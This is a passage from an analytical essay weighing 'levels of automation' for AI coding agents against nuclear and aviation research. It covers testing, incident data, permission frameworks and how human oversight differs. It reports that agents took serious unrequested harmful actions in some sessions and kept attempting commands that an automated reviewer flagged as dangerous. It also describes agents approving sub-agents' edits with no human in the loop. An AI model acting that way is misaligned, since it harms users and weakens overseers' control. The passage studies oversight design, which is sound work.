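A proper test would be much easier to run on coding agents than on nuclear crews. The 1,053 testers each met one unannounced danger, a kind of first surprise that a laboratory with eight crews can hardly study. Researchers could divide a similar pool into four groups of about 260, each with a different level of autonomy. With a baseline catch rate near 14%, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of ten percentage points between two groups. Price expected that designers would never have enough data on human performance. For agents, he may turn out to be wrong about the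 amount of data, but he may still be right that the data must fit each new design, because developers replace their models every few months.

Incident records can't supply the missing evidence. Wang and colleagues classed 453 of 695 publicly reported incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. All twelve of their failure types occurred in both groups, so a low level doesn't rule out any of them. But the records have the same weakness as lists of aircraft accidents, since nobody knows how many uses went well at each level. Many of the low-autonomy cases also involve chatbots or voice assistants, which do quite different work from a coding agent.

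### Where the defenders are right

Levels are useful for setting permissions. The designer of the coding agent used the table of functions to decide which actions to block, which to ask about and which to allow, and software can enforce those choices whatever anyone believes about human performance. Levels fail to predict behaviour in a control room, but that hardly matters for this purpose.

Levels of automation also help researchers set up experiments that others can repeat. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, the agent needed approval for every message in one condition, only when it detected sensitive information in another, and never in a third. Another laboratory could use the same three settings with a coding agent. The names of the conditions are harder to reuse, because the agent in the "No Autonomy" condition writes the message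 itself and waits for approval, which would be about level 5 on the 1978 scale.

Rules need agreed terms as well. Zheng and colleagues describe a framework for reviews at ExxonMobil, where engineers, lawyers and risk specialists have to reach consistent decisions. They class a coding agent's changes to a repository as reversible and an agent's commands to a chemical process as irreversible. A company could require extra review for any system above level A3, and its staff would know roughly which systems the rule covered. That is a reasonable inference from how J3016 works in law, but the evidence on agents is one company's account of its own framework.

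All these uses depend on ranking particular functions or permissions. A company rule of "no agents above level 3" that didn't name a scale would exclude the example agent under Feng and colleagues' scale but allow it under most of the others.

### Where agents differ from plants and cockpits

Reactor operators and airline pilots train for years and hold licences, but anyone can start using an AI agent without training or a licence. Anthropic's economic researchers, who studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, treat it as an open question whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

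One of the critics' best arguments works against them when applied to consumer AI agents. Jamieson and Skraaning objected to evidence from briefly trained students, but such students may closely resemble the users of a shopping or email agent. The student experiments could therefore be a better guide to consumer agents than to the plants and cockpits that prompted them. Professional programmers fall in between, because they are experts in the code but may have no training in supervising an agent.

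The tasks differ too. A relief valve is either open or shut, and a reactor crew has a written procedure, but users of agents often work out what they want as they go. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people change what they counted as correct during a task, which makes it hard to say when an agent has failed, let alone how well its user recovered. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends that users oversee a "mandate", meaning their expectations for how the agent should carry out the work, instead of approving individual actions. That suits open-ended work better than a fixed level does, although it is still only a recommendation.

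The largest difference is that the supervisor may not be a person. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user can be another agent, so a coding agent that approves its sub-agents' edits would count as their approver, and the sub-agents would have the same rank whether or not a human ever looked at the edits. Theories about boredom, workload and fading skills were never meant for software. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, those with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm more often, 6.3% against 2.4%, though users had chosen their own settings and may have been doing different work.

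Replacing the programmer's approval with a good automated check could therefore raise the coding agent's autonomy and reduce the risk at the same time. Claude Code still returns to manual approval after the automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The programmer, who may have approved nothing for hours, then has to take over just when the agent keeps attempting actions that the reviewer flags as dangerous. Bainbridge described operators in this position in 1983.
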